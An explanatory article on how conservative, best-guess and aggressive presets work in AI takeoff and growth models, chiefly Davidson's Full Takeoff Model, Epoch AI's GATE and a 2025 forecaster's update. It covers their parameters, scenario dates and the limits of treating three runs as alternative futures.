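# Conservative, central and aggressive presets in AI takeoff and growth models

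## Presets, scenarios and the models behind them

In interactive models of AI progress, a preset is a named set of assumptions that a user loads together. The names tend to run from "conservative" through "best guess" to "aggressive". When the user picks one, the web page draws a curve of AI capability or economic output over the coming decades. A date is marked on the curve, usually the year in which AI could do all the cognitive work that people do now. People commonly call the result a scenario, and three curves on one chart look like three different futures.

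Two models of this kind are the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, which draws partly on it. Tom Davidson introduced the Full Takeoff Model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The model projects how quickly AI would go from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it. The research group Epoch AI coded the model and put it on a public website. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the site's "playground", where visitors enter their own numbers, and its ready-made reports, one of which compares several runs side by side. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presented the later model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which links AI investment, automation and economic growth.

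### Terms

A *parameter* is a number that the user sets, such as the amount of computation it would take to train a human-level AI. A *preset* sets many parameters at once. Davidson's aggressive preset, for example, uses values that make the transition faster. A *scenario family* is a small set of runs that an author presents as alternative futures. The standard example is a chart with a conservative, a central and an aggressive curve.

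Modellers commonly go beyond a handful of runs in two ways. In a *one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis*, they change one parameter from its low value to its high value and hold the rest fixed. Davidson did this for the Full Takeoff Model and concluded that the computation needed to train human-level AI mattered most for the speed of the transition. In a *Monte Carlo analysis*, they run the model thousands of times, each time drawing the parameters at random from probability distributions. Davidson and Epoch AI did 10,000 such runs.

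Neither method accounts for *structural uncertainty*, or doubt about which mechanisms and equations are right. The Full Takeoff Model, for instance, has no term for training data, so a user who expects a data shortage has no parameter to represent it.

### How the Full Takeoff Model works

Davidson set out to estimate the *takeoff duration*, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. The starting point represents AI with a very large economic effect. Davidson estimates that such AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, but admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary.

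AI could "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes it requires, and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. The milestones therefore describe what AI could do, and firms might take much longer to use it. In this model, *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks. Automating those tasks also requires the world to have enough computing power to run the AI in place of everyone who does them now.

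The model's basic quantity is *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation in a training run with the quality of the algorithms. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. For the largest training run in the world at any moment,

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

"Software" means algorithmic quality. If it doubles, every physical FLOP does the work of two, so that one FLOP with the algorithms of 2025 might be worth ten with those of 2020. "FLOP per dollar" measures the hardware. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add up:

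growth of effective compute = growth of software + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending.

Davidson assumes that a large enough amount of computation would have been sufficient to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. His best guess for this amount, the *AGI training requirement*, is 1e36 FLOP, a one followed by 36 zeros. That is between eleven and twelve *orders of magnitude* (OOMs, or factors of ten) more than a completed training run he cites, which used about 3e24 FLOP. In the model, better algorithms raise the effective compute available to developers and leave the requirement unchanged.

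The *effective FLOP gap* is the ratio between the effective compute needed for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks and the amount needed for AI that can perform 20% of them. It determines how much of the increase in compute counts as takeoff. Davidson's best guess is 1e4, or four orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% mark at 1e32 FLOP. He considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, and the evidence is indirect. The training run for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was about 300 times larger than the one for its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in people and animals suggest about two. A formula in the code calculates the compute needed for the other levels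 of automation.

Once the distance is set, the speed depends first on human investment. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has come with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software, he estimated about 1.25 doublings, from less reliable data. So if cumulative software spending grows by 25% a year, software improves by about 31% a year (25 × 1.25) and doubles roughly every 2.2 years.

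Spending grows at different rates before and after *wake-up*, the point at which investors see AI's economic potential. Davidson places it where AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. The people and equipment in hardware research grow by about 4% a year before wake-up and about 17% a year after it. The number of people in software research grows by about 20% a year before and 25% after. At wake-up, developers also begin using a larger share of the world's AI chips for the biggest training run. That share roughly triples each year until it reaches a ceiling, while total spending on computation doubles about every three years. Davidson based these rates on recent semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory, the expansion of munitions production in wartime, and American defence and space research after the Second World War.

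A simple calculation from human investment alone gives a takeoff of about eight years. Effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once there are no more chips to divert to the largest training run. Diverting chips covers one of the four orders of magnitude needed, and the other three take most of the time. When Davidson ran the same investments through the full simulation, which has more bottlenecks, takeoff lengthened to about twelve years.

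Automation shortens it again, because AI starts to do some of the research that improves AI. Suppose it takes over half of all tasks. People move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice the labour, and AI at least keeps pace on its own tasks. Output doubles. AI can do far more than keep pace, since operators can run many copies, but the tasks that still need people then hold back the total. How strongly they do so depends on a parameter, ρ (rho), which measures how well extra work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. In a simplified version of the model, when AI automates a share *x* of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least

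1 / (1 − *x*)

and at most

1 / (1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/ρ).

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half of all tasks then multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64. The same reasoning applies to the amount of research done per year.

The full model adds another constraint, which is that machines and equipment perform a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs without additional equipment would raise world output only about sixfold, though they would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. Software research is limited by computing power for experiments.

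*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical guide on the website, puts three production functions at the centre of the model: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each turns capital, labour and effective compute into output, given the current level of automation. In every time step the program goes through the same sequence:

1. It multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
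2. It works out from that figure what share of tasks AI can automate, both in the economy at large and in AI research.
3. It calculates how much the economy produces and how much research gets done, now that AI does part of the work.
4. It updates software, hardware and spending, and starts again.

In Davidson's model, capital, effective compute and the level of automation form a feedback loop. More automation speeds up research, faster research increases effective compute, and more effective compute allows more automation, until AI could do every cognitive task. The human labour force and total factor productivity, a measure of how much output an economy gets from given inputs, follow their own paths outside the loop. With all parameters at Davidson's best guesses, the loop shortens takeoff from about twelve years to about five.

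Full automation can also arrive before any training run reaches 1e36. A smaller AI can match a larger one that answers at once if it works on a problem for longer, for example by producing many answers and picking the best. On Davidson's numbers, the world could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time it trained the first one, so it would have a lot of computing power available for longer thinking. He estimates that this could reduce the training compute needed by one to three orders of magnitude. Including it makes the best-guess date of full automation about five years earlier.

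### GATE and the source of investment

GATE also runs on a loop. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms, all of which adds to the world's stock of effective compute. Part of the stock goes into training, which increases the share of tasks that AI can automate. The rest runs AI workers on those tasks. Their work raises world output, which leaves more to invest in the next round. In Epoch AI's documentation, the share of tasks AI can automate stays flat until effective compute passes a threshold, rises by the same amount with each further order of magnitude, and goes flat again once AI can do every task.

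GATE takes some of its numbers from Davidson, including the returns to hardware research, and a few parameters have nearly the same names in both models. But copying a "conservative" value from one model into the other changes its meaning. For example, GATE's default AGI training requirement is 1e36.5 and Davidson's is 1e36, but the two figures use different units and cover different tasks. Davidson counts effective compute relative to the algorithms of 2020, while GATE counts it relative to those of early 2025, so one unit in GATE equals more than one unit in Davidson. GATE's requirement also covers all economically useful work, including physical work, while Davidson's covers only cognitive work.

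The main difference between the models is where investment comes from. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending grows at rates that Davidson chose by hand. He calls these "hacky assumptions" and lists the absence of investors' incentives among the model's limitations. In GATE, investment is the solution to an optimisation problem. An imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI so as to give a representative household the highest possible lifetime well-being. Formally, the planner maximises

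∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c(t)^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt,

where *c* is consumption, β is the rate at which people discount the future, *g* is population growth, and η captures how unwilling people are to shift consumption from one time to another. A dollar that goes into AI today is a dollar of consumption lost, and the planner accepts the loss only if AI will repay it.

The two approaches time the spending differently. In the Full Takeoff Model, it accelerates after AI can automate a noticeable share of the economy. In GATE's default version, the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually automate every task, and invests ahead of the returns. With the default settings, this means investing 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, from the first moment of the simulation. Epoch AI counts this among the model's unrealistic predictions, but the logic is easy to follow. Discussing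 a GATE result with $25 trillion of investment, Epoch AI points out that workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and that full automation would let AI capture much of that sum. Achieving full automation sooner could therefore justify spending far more than the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project.

A user of the Full Takeoff Model can speed up spending without changing anything that would make the spending worthwhile. In GATE, the user might instead raise the returns to software research, and investment would respond. An optional setting in GATE makes investors unsure how much of the economy AI can ever automate. In one of Epoch AI's examples, investors initially think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than half of all tasks, and they drop that belief only when AI passes the halfway mark. Investment and growth are then less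 aggressive than in the default run.

Deriving investment in this way produces equations with no exact solution, so a computer has to search for the best plan, and for some parameter values the search goes wrong. Epoch AI advises anyone who gets a puzzling result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists. It describes GATE's outputs as "conditional forecasts", which hold only if the equations and parameter values are right, and does not offer them as its own predictions.

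### Uncertain values and uncertain structure

Some of the uncertainty in these models is about parameter values. In most of the specific fields where researchers have measured it, the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every one to two years. Davidson assumed a slower doubling, every 2.5 years, for the algorithms that lead to AGI, and estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Users can change this value, and better measurements would narrow its range, without changing the equations.

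Davidson notes that takeoff could be slower than the Full Takeoff Model implies if good training data and environments take a long time to build up, and faster if they come quickly. Davidson suggests that a fuller framework might let developers cross the gap with either more compute or better data, which would require new equations. Rising investment and automation would affect data somewhat as they affect compute, but the supply of good data was not already doubling every one to three years. A user could imitate a data shortage by entering a larger effective FLOP gap, but the simulation would treat it as a need for more computation, which money and better chips can meet.

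The model also leaves out sudden leaps, because capability in it rises smoothly with research effort. Davidson gives a probability of about 6% to a substantial discontinuity around the human level, meaning a single jump equal to more than ten years of progress at earlier rates. A very small effective FLOP gap can mimic some jumps but not all. The 10,000 Monte Carlo runs varied nearly every parameter but still could not account for the rest, so he adjusted the results by eye, adding about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year.

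Adding an option to a model can turn a choice between equations into a setting that a preset could include. GATE normally lets workers move without friction from automated tasks to the remaining ones, but a switch stops them from moving at all. Epoch AI considers neither extreme realistic. Other structural choices in GATE are fixed. It allows only negative values of ρ, so work on one task can never fully make up for a lack of work on another. It also assumes that AI without a body can replace human labour in every task, although many tasks would need robots, and it leaves out advances in technologies other than AI.

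A preset changes a model's parameter values but not its equations, so it can produce only outcomes that those equations allow. The Full Takeoff Model's conservative and aggressive presets can differ in when wake-up occurs and how fast spending rises afterward. Under both, investors respond to automation by spending more, and progress comes only from compute and algorithms. Whether this is a serious weakness depends on how much of the real uncertainty is about the parameter values rather than the equations.

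Views differ on whether three presets cover the range of possible futures. One view is that they come close enough, and that conservative, central and aggressive runs are ready-made futures people can compare and plan for. A second is that it is better to use probability distributions over all the parameters at once. Epoch AI leaned this way in 2023, when it singled out the Monte Carlo analysis as a good summary of the most plausible scenarios under the model. A third is that alternative futures should rest on different mechanisms, such as a data shortage or a sudden jump in capability, because presets that share one set of equations also share its mistakes.

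## What the published presets contain

"Conservative" means something different in each published model. In the Full Takeoff Model, conservative values make takeoff slower. Epoch AI has used the word for runs of GATE in which research yields only modest gains. In an early 2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model, the conservative scenario is a long slump in AI investment and progress.

### The Full Takeoff Model

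Davidson gave each parameter three values and, in his summary for Open Philanthropy, labelled them by their effect on takeoff speed. According to the instructions for Epoch AI's public *Full Takeoff Model* code, the aggressive, best-guess and conservative values correspond to the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution.

One option in the code produces nine scenarios by combining each preset with short, medium or long timelines to AGI. In these runs a separate sheet supplies the AGI training requirement and the effective FLOP gap. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) gives the takeoff duration for five of the combinations, in years:

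| Timeline | Preset | Whole economy | Whole economy, without AI automation | Hardware and software research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Medium | Best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| Medium | Conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 32.3 |
| Short | Best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.4 |
| Long | Best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 18.0 |

With medium timelines, AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in about five months under the aggressive preset and in 27 years under the conservative one, which is almost seventy times as long. A wider effective compute gap can explain only part of this difference. Davidson's plausible range for the gap runs from one to eight orders of magnitude, so at a constant speed the widest gap would take eight times as long to cross as the narrowest. Effective compute must therefore also grow much more slowly under the conservative preset.

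The two effects reinforce each other. Diverting chips to the largest training run covers about one order of magnitude within a few years, which is half the distance if the gap is two orders of magnitude. Davidson estimates that human investment alone could cross a gap of that size in two to three years. If the gap is eight orders of magnitude, diverting chips covers only an eighth of it, and developers have to wait for better chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets to cover the rest.

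The runs also differ in how much AI's own contribution to research and production shortens takeoff. It does so by a factor of about four in the long-timeline run and about 2.8 in the medium best-guess run. The effect is smallest in the conservative run, where takeoff falls from 46.5 years to 27, a factor of about 1.7.

Each preset also produces a date for full automation. In an online discussion, *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a user of the playground reported 2027 with the aggressive preset and 2040 with the best guess. Davidson's summary gives 2044 for the same training requirement and gap. Letting AI think for longer, an option he estimates brings the date forward by about five years, would account for most of the difference.

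He also calculated dates for two other pairs of values. A requirement of 1e33 FLOP with a gap of three orders of magnitude gives 2038, and a requirement of 1e39 FLOP with a gap of six gives 2050. The second requirement is a million times larger, but its date is only twelve years later, partly because the wider gap lets AI that is far from AGI start to speed up research.

On the same website, Epoch AI also uses "aggressive" for a Monte Carlo analysis that differs from the standard one only in its distribution for the AGI training requirement.

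### The most influential values and the reasons for them

In Davidson's one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, the AGI training requirement mattered most for takeoff speed, followed by the effective FLOP gap, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, the returns to software research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy. His list ends with how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back research and how far longer thinking can replace training.

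The evidence on the size of the gap is conflicting. The case for a small gap starts from human brains. In the data Davidson uses, a brain 10% bigger comes with about five extra IQ points. He extrapolates "heroically" (his word) to a brain ten times bigger and gets about 120 extra points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times bigger might need a hundred times more training compute, which would make the gap two orders of magnitude. If training compute instead grows in line with what a brain uses over a lifetime of learning, the gap is only one order of magnitude.

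Firms often have to redesign a job before AI can do part of it, which is another reason to expect a small gap. If AI can "readily" perform a fifth of all tasks, firms need at most a year of such changes to use it for those tasks, so the AI may already be close to doing whole jobs.

The argument for a large gap is that harder tasks may require longer training examples. AI might be able to learn a fifth of cognitive tasks from examples that each take a few seconds of thought, but the hardest ones only from examples that take months. A month is about five orders of magnitude longer than ten seconds, so training on the long examples would need over five orders of magnitude more compute.

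Davidson settled on a gap of four because a gap below about two seems too small given how AI's abilities have improved with training compute, and one much above five seems too large given the data on brains.

The parallelisation penalty is an exponent that determines how much faster research goes when more people work on it at once. With the playground's value of 0.7, doubling research effort makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7). With a value of 0.1, progress is only 1.07 times as fast. In the *Increased Parallelization Penalty* discussion, one user found that going from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by five years under the best-guess preset. Another found a delay of two years under the aggressive preset and three under their own settings. The parameter's effect therefore depends on the rest of the preset, because a slowdown in research has less time to accumulate when everything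 else is fast.

Davidson assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the average cognitive task. For example, by the time AI can readily automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it may have automated 40% of tasks in hardware and software research. AI is therefore already speeding up its own development when takeoff begins.

The *hardware adoption delay* is the time between a chip's design and its commercial release. The conservative value is 2.5 years, about the time it takes to build a new chip factory, and assumes that every better chip needs one. Existing production lines can make some improved designs almost at once, and the aggressive value of zero assumes they can make all of them that quickly. Davidson's best guess of one year averages over improvements that need a new factory and those that don't. Under all three values, manufacturers still need months or years after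 the release to make enough new chips to noticeably increase the world's total computing power.

### GATE's default values and ranges

GATE has a single default value for each parameter. Epoch AI gives a range around most of the defaults in its documentation, but does not combine the low or high ends into conservative and aggressive presets. Besides the settings for doubtful investors and immobile workers, it describes an optional add-on for research whose benefits spill over to competitors. Some of the main values are:

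| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| FLOP gap fraction | 55% | about 40% to 80% |
| Time for software efficiency to double, at the start | 16 months | 8 to 24 months |
| Largest possible software improvement after 2025 | 10,000-fold | 100-fold to 10^12-fold |
| Exponent for the cost of expanding compute quickly | 4 | 3 to 5 |
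| ρ, how well work on one task makes up for another | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |

Epoch AI considers the most important parameters to be the training requirement, the gap fraction, and the returns to hardware and software research. It took the training requirement from a 2020 analysis by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed for transformative AI from comparisons with the human brain and evolution.

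The *FLOP gap fraction* replaces Davidson's effective FLOP gap. It measures how much of the distance between today's largest training run and AGI lies above the 20% mark:

fraction = (C(100%) − C(20%)) / (C(100%) − C(today)),

where C is the base-10 logarithm of the compute needed for that level of automation. GATE starts with a training run of 5e25 FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude below the default requirement. With a fraction of 55%, the last 5.9 of them lie between 20% and full automation. Epoch AI chose this default because several studies expected substantial automation within a decade, and a decade of growth at recent rates would bring training runs to about 10^30.5 FLOP.

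Raising the training requirement in GATE also widens the gap, because GATE sets the gap as a fraction. With the fraction still at 55%, a requirement of 10^33 gives a gap of about four orders of magnitude, and a requirement of 10^41 gives one of more than eight. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the gap stays at whatever number the user entered.

For research, GATE calculates the growth rate of software efficiency as

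g = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ,

where *S* is the current efficiency, *I* is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant that makes growth match today's rate. The exponent φ captures how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve, and λ captures how much researchers get in each other's way. If spending grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows at λ/φ times that rate. Hardware follows the same equation. Epoch AI's default ratio is 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Both are Davidson's numbers, although Epoch AI's explanation of the software value cites a range of estimates whose geometric mean is 2.

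A ceiling then slows this growth. GATE multiplies *g* by the share of possible improvement that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. By default, software can improve by four orders of magnitude after 2025. Once it has improved a hundredfold, two of the four orders of magnitude remain, so the same research effort produces half the growth it would without the ceiling.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for the ceiling is thin. One rough argument compares a leading image classifier with the least computation that theory suggests it could need, which leaves room for about ten orders of magnitude of improvement. Another assumes an AGI that takes 1e36 FLOP to train. A human brain performs about 1e24 FLOP in its first thirty years, which would leave room for twelve orders of magnitude. The default is four because algorithms improved by about four orders of magnitude in the decade after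 2014, and Epoch AI gives better-than-even odds that they will do so again.

With the default settings and variations on them, Epoch AI found that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times the level of early 2025. During automation, the simulated world economy grew roughly 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%. Even under assumptions that Epoch AI called conservative, such as modest returns to hardware and software research, effective compute grew enough to automate most tasks within two decades.

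Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying the general course of automation and calls its numerical predictions much less reliable. One weak point is the start of a run, when the planner makes an implausibly large first investment and about 10% of all tasks are already automated. Epoch AI derived that share from global spending on running AI, and needed it to be above zero so that the model had some computing power for AI workers from the start. In 2023, Davidson thought that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

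GATE's results are just as unreliable at the end of a run. Training compute in GATE is useful mainly because it lets AI automate more tasks, so the planner stops training once AI can do every task. Epoch AI points out that real developers might continue, since more capable AI could do valuable work that no human can do. Epoch AI therefore expects GATE to predict poorly near and after full automation.

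GATE treats all training as one run lasting the entire simulation. Epoch AI calls this clearly false, but it matters less than some of the model's other simplifications. A few large runs already account for most training compute, and because compute grows exponentially, the newest additions always make up most of the total.

### The 2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model

In early 2025 a forecaster revised the Full Takeoff Model with newer data and built three scenarios around the result. The model's original best-guess date for full automation was 2040, and two changes moved it to late 2028.

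The first change raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year in the 2023 settings to about twelvefold. The new rate combines two of Epoch AI's measurements, which showed that the physical compute in leading training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. To reproduce the threefold gain in efficiency, the forecaster kept Davidson's returns of 1.25 and let research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Faster growth alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

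The forecaster's second change was to estimate that systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The estimate was based partly on tests by METR, a group that studies what AI agents can do on their own. The best systems scored about as well as human researchers who worked on the same problems for roughly four hours. Epoch AI had also interviewed AI researchers, who expected software engineering to drive automation in the short term. None of this evidence measures the share of tasks that AI can automate, and the forecaster admitted that the figure was hard to ground in data.

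The new training requirement follows from that figure. The forecaster estimated that o1 embodied about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute, using its price as a rough guide to its size. In Davidson's central values, going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, two to reach 20% and four to go the rest of the way. From 2.5%, just over five orders of magnitude remain, which puts full automation at 2e32 FLOP, compared with Davidson's 1e36. This change alone moved the date to 2032.

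Davidson first estimated the compute needed for AGI, then worked backward to weaker AI. In the revision, the forecaster also reversed this order, starting from existing AI and working forward. A small error about current AI then matters a great deal, since the difference between automating 1% and 10% of research tasks amounts to more than an order of magnitude of effective compute.

The three scenarios vary this starting point, the size of the gap and the rate of growth:

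| | Conservative | Central | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks that 2024 systems could automate | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Gap between 1% and 100% automation | 8 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs |
| Yearly growth of physical compute | 4×, falling to 1.5× by the early 2030s | 4×, falling to about 2.5× by the early 2030s | about 4×, no slowdown |
| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | 1.5× | 3×, falling to about 2.25× | 3× |
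| Full automation | 2035–36 | 2027–28 | end of 2026 |

Effective compute keeps growing twelvefold a year in the aggressive scenario. In the conservative one, growth falls to 2.25-fold a year (1.5 × 1.5), so a tenfold increase takes almost three years instead of about one. The conservative scenario also requires more growth, because its gap of eight orders of magnitude puts full automation at 1e35 FLOP.

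The forecaster projected compute and algorithms for these three scenarios in spreadsheets instead of running the Full Takeoff Model, because the model's playground made it hard to read off exact numbers or adjust growth year by year. The spreadsheets have no feedback loop, so AI that can do a third of research tasks does not speed up the next year's research. The forecaster added a speedup by hand only once AI became the main source of algorithmic progress, about a year before full automation, using results from the full model as a guide.

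The forecaster defended the shortcut by arguing that AI adds little to research until that last year, but accepted that it slightly understates earlier progress. In the central scenario, the speedup brings the date forward by only a year or two. Without it, developers would train an AI with about 5e31 FLOP of effective compute in 2029, in data centres costing about $50 billion, and the forecaster considered that enough for nearly full automation.

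The speedup matters much more for what happens next. When the forecaster ran the updated central values in the full model, algorithms improved by six to seven orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. GATE's default ceiling allows only four orders of magnitude over the entire simulation, so a user would have to raise it to get that much improvement, whatever the other settings.

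The forecaster also wrote a year-by-year account of the central scenario. By the end of 2025, AI can automate about 10% of AI research tasks, and people in technology circles commonly let it draft their emails. In 2026 the share passes 20%, most of society realises what is coming, and investment surges in chips, energy and AI companies. Some industries lay off large numbers of workers. By the end of 2027, AI can do half of the research and outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task that takes less than a week. In 2028 it can do all of the research. Robots are still scarce, so for many people the best-paid work is moving and assembling things under an AI's direction.

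The percentages in this account come from the spreadsheets, and estimates of compute support the cost of the data centres. The layoffs, the public alarm and the people working as robots' hands come from the forecaster's judgement. The same numbers would fit a calmer 2026 or a more hostile public equally well.

The other two scenarios got much shorter accounts. The aggressive one is mostly the central story happening one to two years earlier. It also lists early signs of this path, including AI that matches or beats human researchers on nearly all existing cognitive tests by about the end of 2025, and a tenfold rise in AI companies' revenue that year. The conservative scenario describes an "AI winter". Training runs grow by only three orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and 2035, although each of the two previous GPT generations had added two. AI starts to speed up research noticeably only in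 the early 2030s. The AI of 2035 then improves the algorithms so much that developers can use the same data centres to train its successor, which automates nearly everything.

The forecaster mentioned that a scenario with higher spending and an even wider gap could also be called conservative. It might reach full automation at a similar date, but the years before would have enormous data centres and disappointing AI instead of modest data centres and little investment.

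The dates are also skewed. The aggressive scenario comes only one or two years before the central one, while the conservative scenario comes about eight years after it. The forecast was made in early 2025 with full automation in 2027–28 as its central case, so the aggressive date could not be much earlier. The skew makes the forecaster's mean date, 2030, later than the central scenario.

### One user's own settings

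Users can also choose a set of parameter values to match one person's views. A forecaster who used the 2023 playground recommended loading the best-guess preset and lowering the AGI training requirement from 1e36 to 3e29 FLOP. The lower figure was the median requirement behind the forecaster's earlier story about AI progress over the five years that followed it, so the model's curves could accompany that story.

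Two further changes were optional. One doubled the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5. Davidson had deliberately halved that figure, but the forecaster thought the higher value fitted the historical evidence better. The other reduced the effective FLOP gap from four orders of magnitude to two, since a low training requirement leaves less room for a wide gap.

All three changes speed up AI progress in some respect, but the result differs from the aggressive preset. For example, the forecaster left the hardware adoption delay at one year and kept Davidson's best guesses for how quickly investment grows. The aggressive preset changes these too, whether or not anyone holds all of those views together. A critic can ask the forecaster why software returns should be 2.5, but questioning the aggressive preset as a whole means asking why so many separate quantities should all have values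 that speed up progress.

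## The case for presets as ready-made futures

Few visitors to a model's website have an opinion on every parameter. The Full Takeoff Model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others. A preset fills them all in, so visitors can change the few they have views about and leave the rest to someone who has studied the evidence. The forecaster who lowered the AGI training requirement to 3e29 FLOP recommended this approach in 2023 and suggested that readers spend ten minutes on it. Readers could also try to reproduce the timeline they already believed in and see how hard that was.

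### What a preset offers

Supporters argue that presets make assumptions explicit. A prediction of AGI by 2030 can rest on almost any reasoning, but a model run comes with a list of numbers that other people can check. Epoch AI released the interactive version of GATE partly because it hoped explicit assumptions would make the debate about AI and the economy more transparent.

Explicit numbers also help people find the source of a disagreement. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson found it hard to make takeoff last more than ten years without an AGI training requirement of at least 1e38 FLOP, a hundred times his best guess. Two people who expect takeoffs of three and fifteen years can therefore argue about how hard AGI is to train, which there is at least some evidence about. Trent Kannegieter, who tested the parallelisation penalty, defended the best-guess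 preset as a baseline for a similar reason: if every other value stays the same, any change in the result comes from the one under discussion.

Presets work less well when a user switches from one to another. One reviewer of Davidson's report noticed that the conservative preset removed the explosive growth that appears with the best guesses. The reviewer already knew two parameters that could have this effect and set both back to their usual values, but the explosive growth did not return. Although all the assumptions were visible on the page, there were too many for the reviewer to work out which of the other values was responsible.

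Presets appeal to writers because they provide a timeline whose parts fit together. Suppose a novelist wants takeoff to be two years shorter than in an earlier draft, with AGI as hard to train as before. In Davidson's model, full automation then arrives about three years later than in the earlier draft. A shorter takeoff means a smaller gap between AGI and the weaker AI that speeds up research, so the weaker AI arrives later and has less time to help. A writer working without a model could easily miss this delay.

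Presets also give a range of outcomes with few model runs. Three runs of the Full Takeoff Model span takeoffs from five months to 27 years, while a Monte Carlo analysis takes thousands of runs. Planners can then look for actions that make sense under every preset. The forecaster behind the 2025 update, for example, expected governments to have between one and five years to act once AI had become the most important thing going on in the world. The forecaster recommended having draft legislation ready, which would be useful whether they had one year or five, and warned against desperate measures that would do harm if there turned out to be more time.

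Stories may also reach more people than distributions do. One reader complained that the 2025 update had received about a tenth as many upvotes as a recent fictional account of an AI takeover. Another replied that people find it hard to empathise with dry numbers.

### A run that became the basis of a story

The 2023 forecaster's run is a good example of what a writer can get from a preset. The forecaster lowered the best-guess preset's training requirement to 3e29 FLOP, and optionally raised the software returns and narrowed the effective FLOP gap. With all three changes, AGI requires only five orders of magnitude more training compute than the 3e24 FLOP run that Davidson cites, and AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks requires three orders of magnitude more.

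In the resulting run, AI can automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. AI progress becomes explosive in mid-2028, a point the forecaster called the singularity. When writing the story almost two years earlier, the forecaster had expected the singularity at about that date, so the forecaster tentatively declared the run "canon", meaning its numbers now belonged to the world of the story.

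The run supplied the story's missing figure for how much AI research AI could do each year. The forecaster had independent reasons for the two optional changes and did not simply adjust the settings to get the hoped-for date. But the matching dates are still weak evidence that 2028 is right, because the story and the run both start from a requirement of 3e29 FLOP. If that figure is far too low, both are wrong.

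One reader responded to the run by asking whether a global moratorium on AGI research was possible. Another quoted the dates, asked how long the forecaster expected humanity to survive, and offered a bet. Neither asked about the training requirement, although Davidson's best guess was more than three million times higher than the value used in the run. They were right to treat the run as a forecast, since the forecaster had presented it as one. But according to the argument from visible assumptions, their interest in the date should have led them to examine the assumption behind it, and it did not.

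### The middle run and the default

The case for presets depends on people reading each run as what would follow if its values were right. Scenario planners have long warned that people shown three scenarios take the middle one as the forecast and neglect the other two. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) left a middle scenario out of their experiment so that people would think about the extremes.

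The United Nations' low, medium and high population projections are a familiar set of three. In the high variant, women eventually have half a child more on average than in the medium variant, and in the low variant half a child fewer. Death rates and migration are the same in all three. News reports usually quote only the medium variant, as "the UN projection".

Defenders of presets can reasonably reply that this is no mistake, because the UN's demographers intend the medium variant as their central projection, just as Davidson means his best guesses literally. The outer variants are easier to misread as the limits of what could happen. They leave out all uncertainty about deaths and migration, and they assume that fertility differs from the medium variant in the same direction in every country at once.

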